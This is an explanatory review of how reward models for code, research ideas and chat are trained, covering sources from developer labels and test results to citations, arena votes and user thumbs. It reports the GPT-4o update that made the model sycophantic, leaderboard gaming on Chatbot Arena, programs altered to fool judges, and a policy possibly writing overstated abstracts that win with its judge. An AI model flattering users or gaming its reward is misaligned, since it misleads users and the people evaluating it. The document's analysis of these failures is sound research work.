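| Which is more efficient? | 74.9 | 10.6 | 78 |
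| Which is more secure? | 59.7 | 73.9 | 87 |

Developers scored low on security mainly because they saw no difference between the programs, not because they chose the flawed one. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three questions, so they didn't realise how much they were missing. If the interface had forced them to choose, most of the security labels would have been close to guesses.

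Each comparison took a developer 7.8 minutes on average, so three verdicts on a pair took about 23 minutes of work. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per pair, but they assumed California's minimum wage, and experienced programmers usually earn far more.

Developers did best at identifying the correct program, which tests could also have done. The best language model in the 2024 comparison identified it only 68.9% of the time. On security, however, several models scored above 95%, perhaps because they had learned the kinds of flaw that the analyser looks for. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the developers' scores are more useful than the gap between developers and models.

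The study also gives some evidence that comments can mislead a grader, as the one in program C might. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained small models to compare programs whose comments had been removed. Restoring the comments lowered one model's accuracy in judging correctness from 63.0% to 59.1%, and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%.

For a fourth set of pairs, the developers chose the program they would rather use. Out of 309 tasks, the researchers ended up with 145 pairs on which the three developers' choices didn't conflict. The best model agreed with the developers on 71.7% of these.

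### Votes cast after running the programs

Reading the code is a poor way to compare two web pages or games, because a small edit can completely change what appears on the screen. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore built BigCodeArena, a website that runs the code before people vote on it.

A user types a request, and two anonymous models each write a program. The site shows the results together once both have finished, so that users don't favour the faster model. Users can play a game, click through a web page or edit the code. They then vote for one program, call it a tie, or mark both as bad.

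Over five months in 2025, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations involving ten models. Most users came through open-source communities and received free access to the models instead of pay. The researchers also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. They removed conversations that had only one exchange or in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes.

Zhuo and colleagues used these votes to test 15 general-purpose models as judges. They call the test a reward-model benchmark, but they only prompted the judges and didn't train any of them on preferences. Each judge predicted whether the user had preferred one program, the other, or neither, first from the code alone and then from the code and its output, which could be text or a screenshot.

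The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the judges. The last column is the average gain, in percentage points, for the 13 judges that improved overall when they saw the output.

| Type of task | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, code only | With output | GPT-4o, code only | With output | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 61.6 | 65.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 3.4 |
| Games | 58.8 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 5.4 |
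| Creative coding | 67.1 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 72.1 | 2.9 |
| Diagrams | 56.4 | 76.5 | 55.7 | 69.8 | 13.7 |
| Scientific computing | 57.4 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 6.9 |
| Problem solving | 52.2 | 63.1 | 43.8 | 57.5 | 6.8 |
| All | 58.7 | 66.2 | 54.6 | 63.8 | 5.3 |

Seeing the output helped most with diagrams, where one picture shows nearly everything that matters. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains on problem solving as smaller, but on average these gains were larger than those on games and web design. The output may have helped so little with web design because the judges saw only the first screen of a page, whereas the voters could click on it. The other two judges, both from the InternVL3 family, became less accurate, with the larger one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%.

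The voters had seen the programs run, so it isn't surprising that judges agreed with them more often after seeing the output than when they had only the code. The study didn't test whether running a program improves people's votes. That would have required other people to vote on the same pairs from the code alone, and gold labels to compare the two sets of votes. Even with the output, the best judge agreed with the voters only 66.2% of the time. Each conversation had only one vote, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement reflects differences in taste.

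### Learning from the history of a program

Votes are slow to collect, and tests require code that runs on its own. Most real code doesn't, because it relies on other files and libraries. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) therefore looks for preferences in records of programmers' revisions. If a programmer rewrites program B as program A and the project keeps the change, that suggests A is better.

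The reward models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained in two stages. The first stage used more than 110,000 general preferences about ordinary text and code to teach broad qualities such as relevance and helpfulness. The second used more than 350,000 preferences about code, covering eight programming languages and five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

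Many of the second-stage pairs came from code changes saved on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The researchers selected changes that affected a single file and had been accepted into a project. Several language models checked that each change had one clear purpose, such as fixing a security flaw, and a model then wrote a request that both the old and new versions could plausibly answer. The researchers added programs from coding contests, measured for correctness, speed and memory use, and programs into which they had inserted bugs.

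Most training pairs come with an instruction that names the criterion to apply. The same reward model can then prefer one response for readability and rate both about equally for correctness, as in Coyne's proposal for separate labels.

The training objective adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One trains the model to keep predicting the text of the preferred program, like the text loss that Wu and Choudhury tested. The other keeps the average of each pair's scores close to zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone does not do.

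The next table shows accuracy in percent on the researchers' own benchmark of about 8,900 pairs. All the models have eight billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a general-purpose reward model.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Themis | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
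| Without the two extra terms | 89.4 | 82.0 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| Also without the first stage | 86.4 | 81.9 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 85.1 |
| Correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Readability pairs only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 72.0 |
| Security pairs only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 | 73.4 |

Removing the first stage lowered the score by about two points in a model that already lacked the extra terms. The drop was largest for correctness and almost zero for speed. No run in this comparison omits the second stage, so its contribution is harder to measure. Skywork's scores suggest that general preferences are a fair guide to correctness but a much poorer one to speed.

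Themis leads by a wide margin, but many of its training and test pairs were collected from GitHub changes in the same way. Paul and colleagues used different projects and dates for the two sets, which prevents simple memorisation, but Themis may still have an advantage over models not trained on this sort of pair.

### Transfer between criteria and languages

Paul and colleagues call the transfer between criteria strong, but the results in their table justify a more cautious description. A model trained only on correctness chose the faster program 58.8% of the time and the more readable one 62.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Skywork did better on both. The model trained only on readability scored 71.1% on readability itself, 15 points below the full version of Themis. Training on pairs about other criteria evidently helps with readability too, although some of the gap may come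 from the full version's larger training set.

Transfer between programming languages was better. Paul and colleagues measured it by training three of their models on 50,000 pairs each, drawn from all eight languages, from Python alone or from Java alone. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent on six of the languages.

| Training pairs | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | C# | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
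| All eight languages | 85.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| Python only | 86.0 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| Java only | 81.4 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 75.4 |

Training on a single language gained less than a point in that language and lost up to 15 points in others. The Python-trained model did almost as well on JavaScript, which, like Python, does not require programmers to declare each variable's data type. It did much worse on Java, C++, C# and Go, which generally fix those types in advance. These results were measured across thousands of pairs, whereas the evidence for InstructGPT's transfer to code was a few chosen examples.

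Developers have reason to vary their training data, because replacing some Python pairs with pairs from other languages barely reduces accuracy on Python and greatly improves it on other languages.

Paul and colleagues also tested the reward models on correct and incorrect programs that had been altered to fool a judge. Skywork's accuracy was about 57%, compared with 72% to 75% for Themis at the same size and 81% to 83% for the largest Themis model. The tests used a fixed set of programs rather than programs written by a policy in training.

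### A reward model trained on test results

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, used their reward model to train policies. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained language model, by reinforcement learning on 24,000 contest problems with reliable tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. Because the model improved over time, these programs ranged from broken attempts to good solutions.

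The researchers made training pairs by matching a program that passed every test with one that failed at least one test for the same problem. They added pairs in which the losing program was a solution to a different problem, which taught the reward model to check whether the code answered the request. They trained it on these pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, but no rater had compared the programs.

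A reward model that only reads code might give a high score to a program that can't run. Zhu and colleagues therefore extract the program from the policy's answer and check its syntax first. If the check fails, the reward is 0. Otherwise, with z as the reward model's score, it is

reward = ln(1 + exp(z))

The reward for a valid program is always above zero. A program with a score of −2 gets 0.13, and one with a score of 3 gets 3.05. Even a very poor valid program therefore gets a higher reward than one with broken syntax.

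The researchers then trained new policies on the contest problems with different rewards. The table shows the average percentage of programs that passed the tests on four benchmarks. AceCodeRM is an earlier reward model for code.

| Reward used in training | 8-billion-parameter policy | 14-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
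| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

Training with CodeScaler produced better policies than training with the tests, although CodeScaler had learned from test results and was less accurate than the tests. Given a correct and an incorrect program from the earlier training run, it scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to CodeScaler's more detailed scores. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm compares several programs for the same problem. If a policy writes eight programs and all fail, the tests give each one zero, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. CodeScaler can still score a nearly correct program above one that is far from correct. This fits the theorem of Razin and colleagues that a reward model needs enough variation in its scores, as well as accuracy, to train a policy quickly.

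When the researchers counted programs that passed over 70% of the tests as winners when training the reward model, the trained policy's average fell from 38.6 to 37.9. They suspect that some of those programs had serious errors that the tests only partly exposed.

The quality of the tests also mattered. Policies trained with CodeScaler scored 11.6 on the CodeForces benchmark when CodeScaler's own training pairs came from a collection with automatically generated tests, compared with 16.0 with the usual version.

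CodeScaler needed tests for its own training, but it can then score solutions to problems that have none. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 new problems and added them to the original 24,000. The policy trained on the combined set averaged 39.6, which they describe as a gain of 14.6 points without test cases. Training with CodeScaler on the original problems alone had already reached 38.6, so the extra problems added only about one point.

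CodeScaler's main benefit in best-of-n sampling was speed. It chose among eight programs about as well as a method that wrote and ran new tests for each problem, but took 0.31 seconds per problem instead of 3.20.

### From code to mathematics and chat

Zhu and colleagues also tested CodeScaler on RM-Bench, the benchmark that separates correctness from style, and compared it with the Skywork model in the table above. The figures are accuracy in percent.

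| Part of RM-Bench | Skywork-Reward-V2 | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 73.6 | 76.9 |
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Chat | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Safety | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | 67.0 | 71.8 |

CodeScaler's specialised training used only code, but the model's lead over the comparison model was larger in mathematics than in code. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves a reward model's judgement in general. If the two models differ in anything besides the code training, transfer may not explain the whole lead.

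The gain on the hardest pairs suggests that training on test results may teach a reward model to pay less attention to presentation, because a wrong program fails its tests however well it reads. That would also help the model judge well-written wrong answers outside coding, such as one about Schrödinger's cat.

The improvement did not extend to every quality of code. On the Themis benchmark, CodeScaler scored 79.1% overall and Skywork 80.0%. The two were almost equal on correctness, and CodeScaler was slightly worse on readability, speed and security. Learning which programs pass tests may therefore help a reward model more with a mathematics question than with judging which of two working programs is easier to maintain.

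### Agents that repair real repositories

The solution to a contest problem is one short program. A software agent instead receives a bug report from a real project, searches the project's files, edits the code over many steps and submits a patch (a set of changes). A reward model judging this work may have to read a very long record of what the agent did.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained such a reward model on agents' attempts to fix bugs. It reads the whole record and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the patch solved the problem. The score is

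score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The training labels came from running tests on each patch, with no comparisons, so this is a reward model only in the wider sense that it supplies a reward.

The researchers had an agent make 32 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, and let the reward model choose one. This raised the share of problems solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for one agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for another. Among rival methods that wrote and ran new tests, the best reached 54.6% for the first agent and 67.6% for the second.

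Tests written by a model can be wrong. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that for a small share of problems, up to 10% of these tests could rank an incorrect patch above a correct one. It also found that graders that don't run code can rely on superficial clues, so neither kind of check was reliable alone.

In reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined the two. A patch that passes the tests earns 1 plus the reward model's score, and a finished patch that fails earns only the score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, two passing patches might earn 1.9 and 1.2, while two failing ones earn 0.7 and 0.1. The tests decide which group a patch belongs to, and the reward model ranks the patches within each group. (An unfinished attempt loses half a point.)

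An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests only. On four other benchmarks, the reward model alone did about as well as the tests alone, and combining them worked best on all four. In contrast, training with CodeScaler alone gave better results than training with tests. CodeScaler's contest problems were shorter and had more reliable tests, which may have made a good reward easier to learn.

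Shum and colleagues also show why best-of-n results can mislead. Two reward models looked equally good when they selected among an agent's attempts, improving its results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used for reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that made training collapse was worse at separating correct from incorrect patches across the whole range, and its scores were poorly calibrated. About 90% of the patches that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.9 are correct. Best-of-n depends only on the highest-scoring patch, but a policy learns from the scores of all its attempts.

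All these results count a patch as successful if it passes the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether the projects' maintainers would accept such patches. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions from AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

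The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, could not revise their patches after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. But the result does show how much of a maintainer's judgement the tests in these projects left out, and a reward model trained only on those tests' results has no direct way to learn the missing part.

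### Which labels record a preference

These studies all train or test models that score code, but the labels they use come from very different places.

| Data | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| BigCodeArena | A user's vote after running both programs |
| Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, programs that developers would use | The choices of three developers |
| Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, other pairs | Tests, instruction counts or a security analyser |
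| Themis, second stage | Programmers' revisions, contest measurements or inserted bugs |
| CodeScaler | Tests |
| SWE-RM | Tests |

Only the first two rows contain preference labels in the strict sense, meaning that raters chose them. CodeScaler's labels have the same form, but tests decided every winner. Its results show that a reward model trained on good tests can judge programs that have none. They don't show that ordinary raters can replace experts, because experts had already put their knowledge of the correct answers into the tests.

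Tests are a better source of correctness labels than human judgement wherever someone can write good ones. Developers were fairly accurate at comparing short programs, but they took minutes to do what a computer could do in seconds. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students often approved incorrect programs even though they could run the code. A computer can also measure speed and memory use directly. Security is harder to label. An analyser finds only the flaws it has rules for, and general programmers overlooked most of those flaws, so the labels probably need to come from specialists.

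Learned preferences are more useful for judging whether a game is enjoyable, a diagram is clear or a page looks right, because there the developer wants to know what users think. They can also cover readability, although the best evidence for this comes from programmers' revisions rather than raters' choices. Coding products can collect further signals from their users.

Deciding whether a patch belongs in a project is closer to an expert judgement, because the maintainer knows the rest of the code and has to keep working with it after the change. Themis comes nearest to learning this judgement, since its GitHub pairs come from changes that projects accepted. But the program labelled as worse in each pair is the older version of the code, not a patch that a maintainer rejected.

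## Preferences gathered from citations, votes and user feedback

The GitHub changes in Themis's training data came from programmers working on their own projects, not from people paid to compare code. Scientists citing the papers they use, visitors voting for a chatbot's reply and ChatGPT users pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down leave similar records. Developers can collect these records in huge numbers at little cost. The records also come from people doing real tasks, such as a parent who will use a reply about paracetamol to measure out the syrup, whereas a contractor paid to compare two such replies won't act on either.

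Developers who gather preferences from citations, votes and user feedback don't control who responds or what they compare. If people who respond differ from people who don't, the data have selection bias. For example, one parent may press thumbs-up for a kind reply that gives the wrong dose of medicine, while another who got the right dose presses nothing. Popularity also distorts the data, because people can cite or vote for only what they come across, and they come across famous things more often. Some of this data doesn't record comparisons at all, since a thumbs-up rates a single reply, and two papers can have very different citation counts although nobody compared them.

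### Pairs of papers matched by citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train a judge of research ideas. They started with 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. Without this matching, a judge could do well just by favouring older papers and busier fields.

In each pair, the paper with more citations counted as the better one. The two citation counts had to differ by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would make a pair, but papers with 100 and 80 would not, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

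The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and names the one it expects to have more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The citation counts are therefore used as the correct answers, although they record what thousands of researchers chose to cite.

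At test time, the judge sees each pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and must be right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The table shows percentage scores for two Qwen3 models. An asterisk marks rows where the judge trained only on computer science papers.

| Test pairs | 4 billion parameters, before | After | 30 billion parameters, before | After |
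|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fields and years as training | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics* | 71.1 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Physics* | 51.8 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Biology | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Conference review scores | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The larger judge did about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6% on the first set of pairs. Their scores differed by 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to show which is better.

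The improvement persisted in later years. Some of the 2025 papers might have been in the Qwen3 models' pretraining data, so Tong and colleagues also separately examined papers that appeared after the models' release. On these, the larger judge's score still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%.

Transfer between fields was less even. After training on computer science alone, the two Qwen3 judges improved in physics by about two fifths as much as they did after training on every field. Part of the gap may come from training on a tenth as much data. But the older Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters did almost as well in physics either way, scoring 79.1% after training on computer science alone and 79.4% after training on every field. It is unclear why the two families differ.

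Biology was the hardest test because the papers came from a separate website and a field largely missing from the training data. The two judges gained only 3.1 and 5.6 points, or five and nine more correct answers on 160 pairs, even though the test used only pairs with a wide gap in citations.

### Whether citations stand in for expert judgement

A citation usually comes from someone who knows the field and found the paper worth mentioning, so thousands of citations might add up to an expert verdict that no developer could afford to buy. Tong and colleagues argue roughly this, describing citations as a community's verdict and citing the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint judgement of qualified people.

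In 88.5% of pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a judge trained only on citations picked the one that expert reviewers had scored higher. But these pairs were unusually easy. The researchers removed submissions whose reviewers lacked confidence or disagreed with each other, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by score. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A judge that can tell an excellent submission from a very poor one might still be little help in choosing between two good ones, which is where people most need an expert.

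The same judge also predicted online attention 86.3% of the time, with attention measured by counting mentions in places such as social media and the news. These results could mean that good papers attract citations, high scores and attention alike, or that the judge learned which topics are fashionable.

Fame can't fully explain the Qwen3 judges' improvement. Training still raised their scores by between 8 and 12 points in a test where both papers in each pair came from the same computer scientist, subfield and quarter of the year, and in another where the two papers had closely matched topics. But papers can attract citations for many reasons besides the quality of their ideas, and the judge reads only an abstract, which doesn't show whether a proof is valid or an experiment is sound.

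In Coyne's terms, these labels are evidence of what a community values. They are good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of which work is correct or will matter in the long run. Citation counts from July 2026 can't be used to identify a 2025 paper whose importance takes ten years to emerge. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also compare the judge only with other language models, so the study doesn't show how well an experienced researcher would do on the same pairs.

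### An idea generator trained with the judge

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge as a reward model. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes titles and abstracts for eight possible follow-ups. The judge compares every pair of follow-ups, and the reward for each is the share of its comparisons that it wins. An idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

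After training on 4,000 papers, the 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on papers published after the training period. Three large language models picked the winners by majority vote.

When the same policy was trained against a version of the judge that had never learned from citations, it still beat the original model 73.0% and 70.5% of the time in the two tests. Citation data added 8.5 points in one test and 12.5 in the other, so most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

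No one established that the ideas were good, either. The three models that chose the winners received the same instruction as the reward model, to predict which abstract would have more citations. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of real papers, but those papers, unlike the ideas, didn't come from a model trained over thousands of rounds to score well with such a judge. An abstract that overstates what the research could achieve might score well with both the reward model and the three evaluators. Tong and colleagues list the lack of experimental validation as a limitation.

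### When individual researchers disagree

A citation count also hides disagreement. If half of a field's researchers want new concepts and the other half want widely applicable methods, the total doesn't show what either half would choose. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to predict individual choices. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals, 15 for training and 10 for testing. Unlike citations, these comparisons were made for the study. The proposals came from published papers, with the results rewritten as aims.

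A language model first scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. A preference is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two proposals, plus some rules for special cases:

preference for A = Σ weight × (A's score − B's score) + rules

Two researchers can agree on every score and still prefer different research because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose A scores one point higher than B on novelty and two points lower on generality. A researcher who weights novelty at 3 and generality at 1 gets a difference of 3 − 2 = 1 and prefers A. One who weights both at 1 gets 1 − 2 = −1 and prefers B.

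Fan and colleagues start everyone with the same population weights and adjust them to each person's 15 choices. They describe two researchers who judged the same ten test pairs and disagreed on five. A model that isn't personalised can match only one of them on each of those five pairs, so it can match at most 15 of their 20 choices. The population model matched 11 and the personalised version matched 14. One researcher's matches rose from four to eight, while the other's fell from seven to six.

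Personalisation made little difference across the seven researchers. On a measure that gives more weight to confident choices, the population model scored 0.680 and the personalised version 0.693, a gap equivalent to about one of the 70 test comparisons. The population model also beat every rival method in the study, the best of which scored 0.642 after learning from each person's choices. Some of that lead may come from the scoring, which requires a method to give the same answer when the proposals swap places. A formula built on differences always does, but a prompted language model may not.

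These results show that two researchers can want very different things, but not how common this is. Two people choosing at random would also disagree on about half the pairs. Because each researcher made all their choices in one sitting, the study can't separate lasting taste from the inconsistency that other raters show. The "population" preferences came from three language models, not from scientists. The models had read the proposals, the finished papers and information about how the community received them.

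Fan and colleagues also tried starting from Tong and colleagues' judge instead of their own population model. That judge, which was given only titles, abstracts and dates, scored 0.644 after the same personalisation. This was better than a general-purpose judge (0.583) but worse than their own model. Citations may therefore give a reasonable first guess about a researcher's taste.

A second experiment recorded how twenty researchers from several fields used a website that suggested research directions. Where the personalised ranking disagreed with that of a language model given the same history, the site showed the two suggestions side by side in random order without saying where they came from. Excluding ties, the researchers engaged more with the personalised suggestion 68.4% of the time. Because the order was random and the source hidden, this result is better evidence of what caused the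 engagement than ordinary usage records are. It doesn't show that the chosen directions led to better research.

### Public votes as a target

Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes trained one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, has let visitors compare anonymous models since 2023. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes the resulting ranking. Visitors choose their own prompts, so the votes cover questions a research team might never think to ask, but nobody checks whether the winning reply was right.

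The ranking is prestigious enough that developers have a reason to train for it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Companies could then publish only the best score.

Luck alone would give such a company an advantage. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but random variation in the votes typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the 27 scores would then be about 20 points too high on average.

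Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the real effect is small. It objected that a plot in the original paper, which suggested a gain of over 100 points, came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes. Arena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it, subject to capacity. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

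Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for bias in what visitors prefer. Choosing the version that visitors like best is a form of best-of-n selection with the public as the reward model. If visitors tend to favour a chatty style, the chattiest of the 27 versions will keep winning however many new votes arrive. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, which is true only if "better" means "more popular with visitors". The programmer Simon Willison similarly complained that the site's first, shorter response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

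Llama 4 gives some reason to worry about rankings based on user votes. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, which puzzled users who found it worse than some lower-ranked models. The article notes that Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users. If so, the votes and the users' complaints were about different models, and both could have been accurate.

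Developers can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, and the trained model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts like those visitors send. Arena pointed out that a language model judges the replies, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded. It does show that training on such prompts improves results on similar ones. Singh and colleagues fear that models learn to suit the site at the expense of general quality, but to establish that, we would need to see performance elsewhere stall or fall.

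Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received under a third. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking and believed Arena was showing them too rarely.

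Since September 2025, LMArena, as the site then called itself, has recorded changes to its ranking method in a public log.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, shows what can happen when user approval enters the reward directly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

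The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the honest reply wins. If the ratings supply 40% of the reward, the honest reply gets 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed and still has the larger weight.

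Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the required pre-release tests measured. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

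The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and thumbs were also part of the new reward. A model that learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the test and the reward. Such a test can show that a change makes users happier with the replies, but OpenAI needed a standard independent of user approval to learn whether they were right to be happier. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help if people come to regret bad advice, but some may never find out that it was bad.

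This episode provides some evidence, but not proof, that thumbs-up data cause sycophancy and that experts know better than users. OpenAI made several changes at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison in which it removed only the thumbs signal. The testers noticed that something was wrong but did not identify it, and we don't know how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

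Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

### Accepted suggestions in code editors

Some code editors predict what a programmer will type next and show it in grey. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The September 2025 post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes how Cursor, which makes such an editor, trains on these choices. The post's results are self-reported.

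The post gives an example of a reward for a model that should make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. Because the method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions, Cursor releases new versions to users frequently and collects fresh data from each, which reduces the shift to new kinds of output.

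Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both versions had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. This helps someone trying to concentrate, but it is not evidence that the code was better.

Acceptance is also a quick judgement. A programmer might accept the function that returns spoonfuls instead of millilitres and discover the mistake a week later, after the editor has recorded a success. A company could look for such cases by checking whether accepted code is still there after some time, or by running tests on a sample of it. The first check would still depend on what programmers noticed, while good tests could catch the error even if nobody had.
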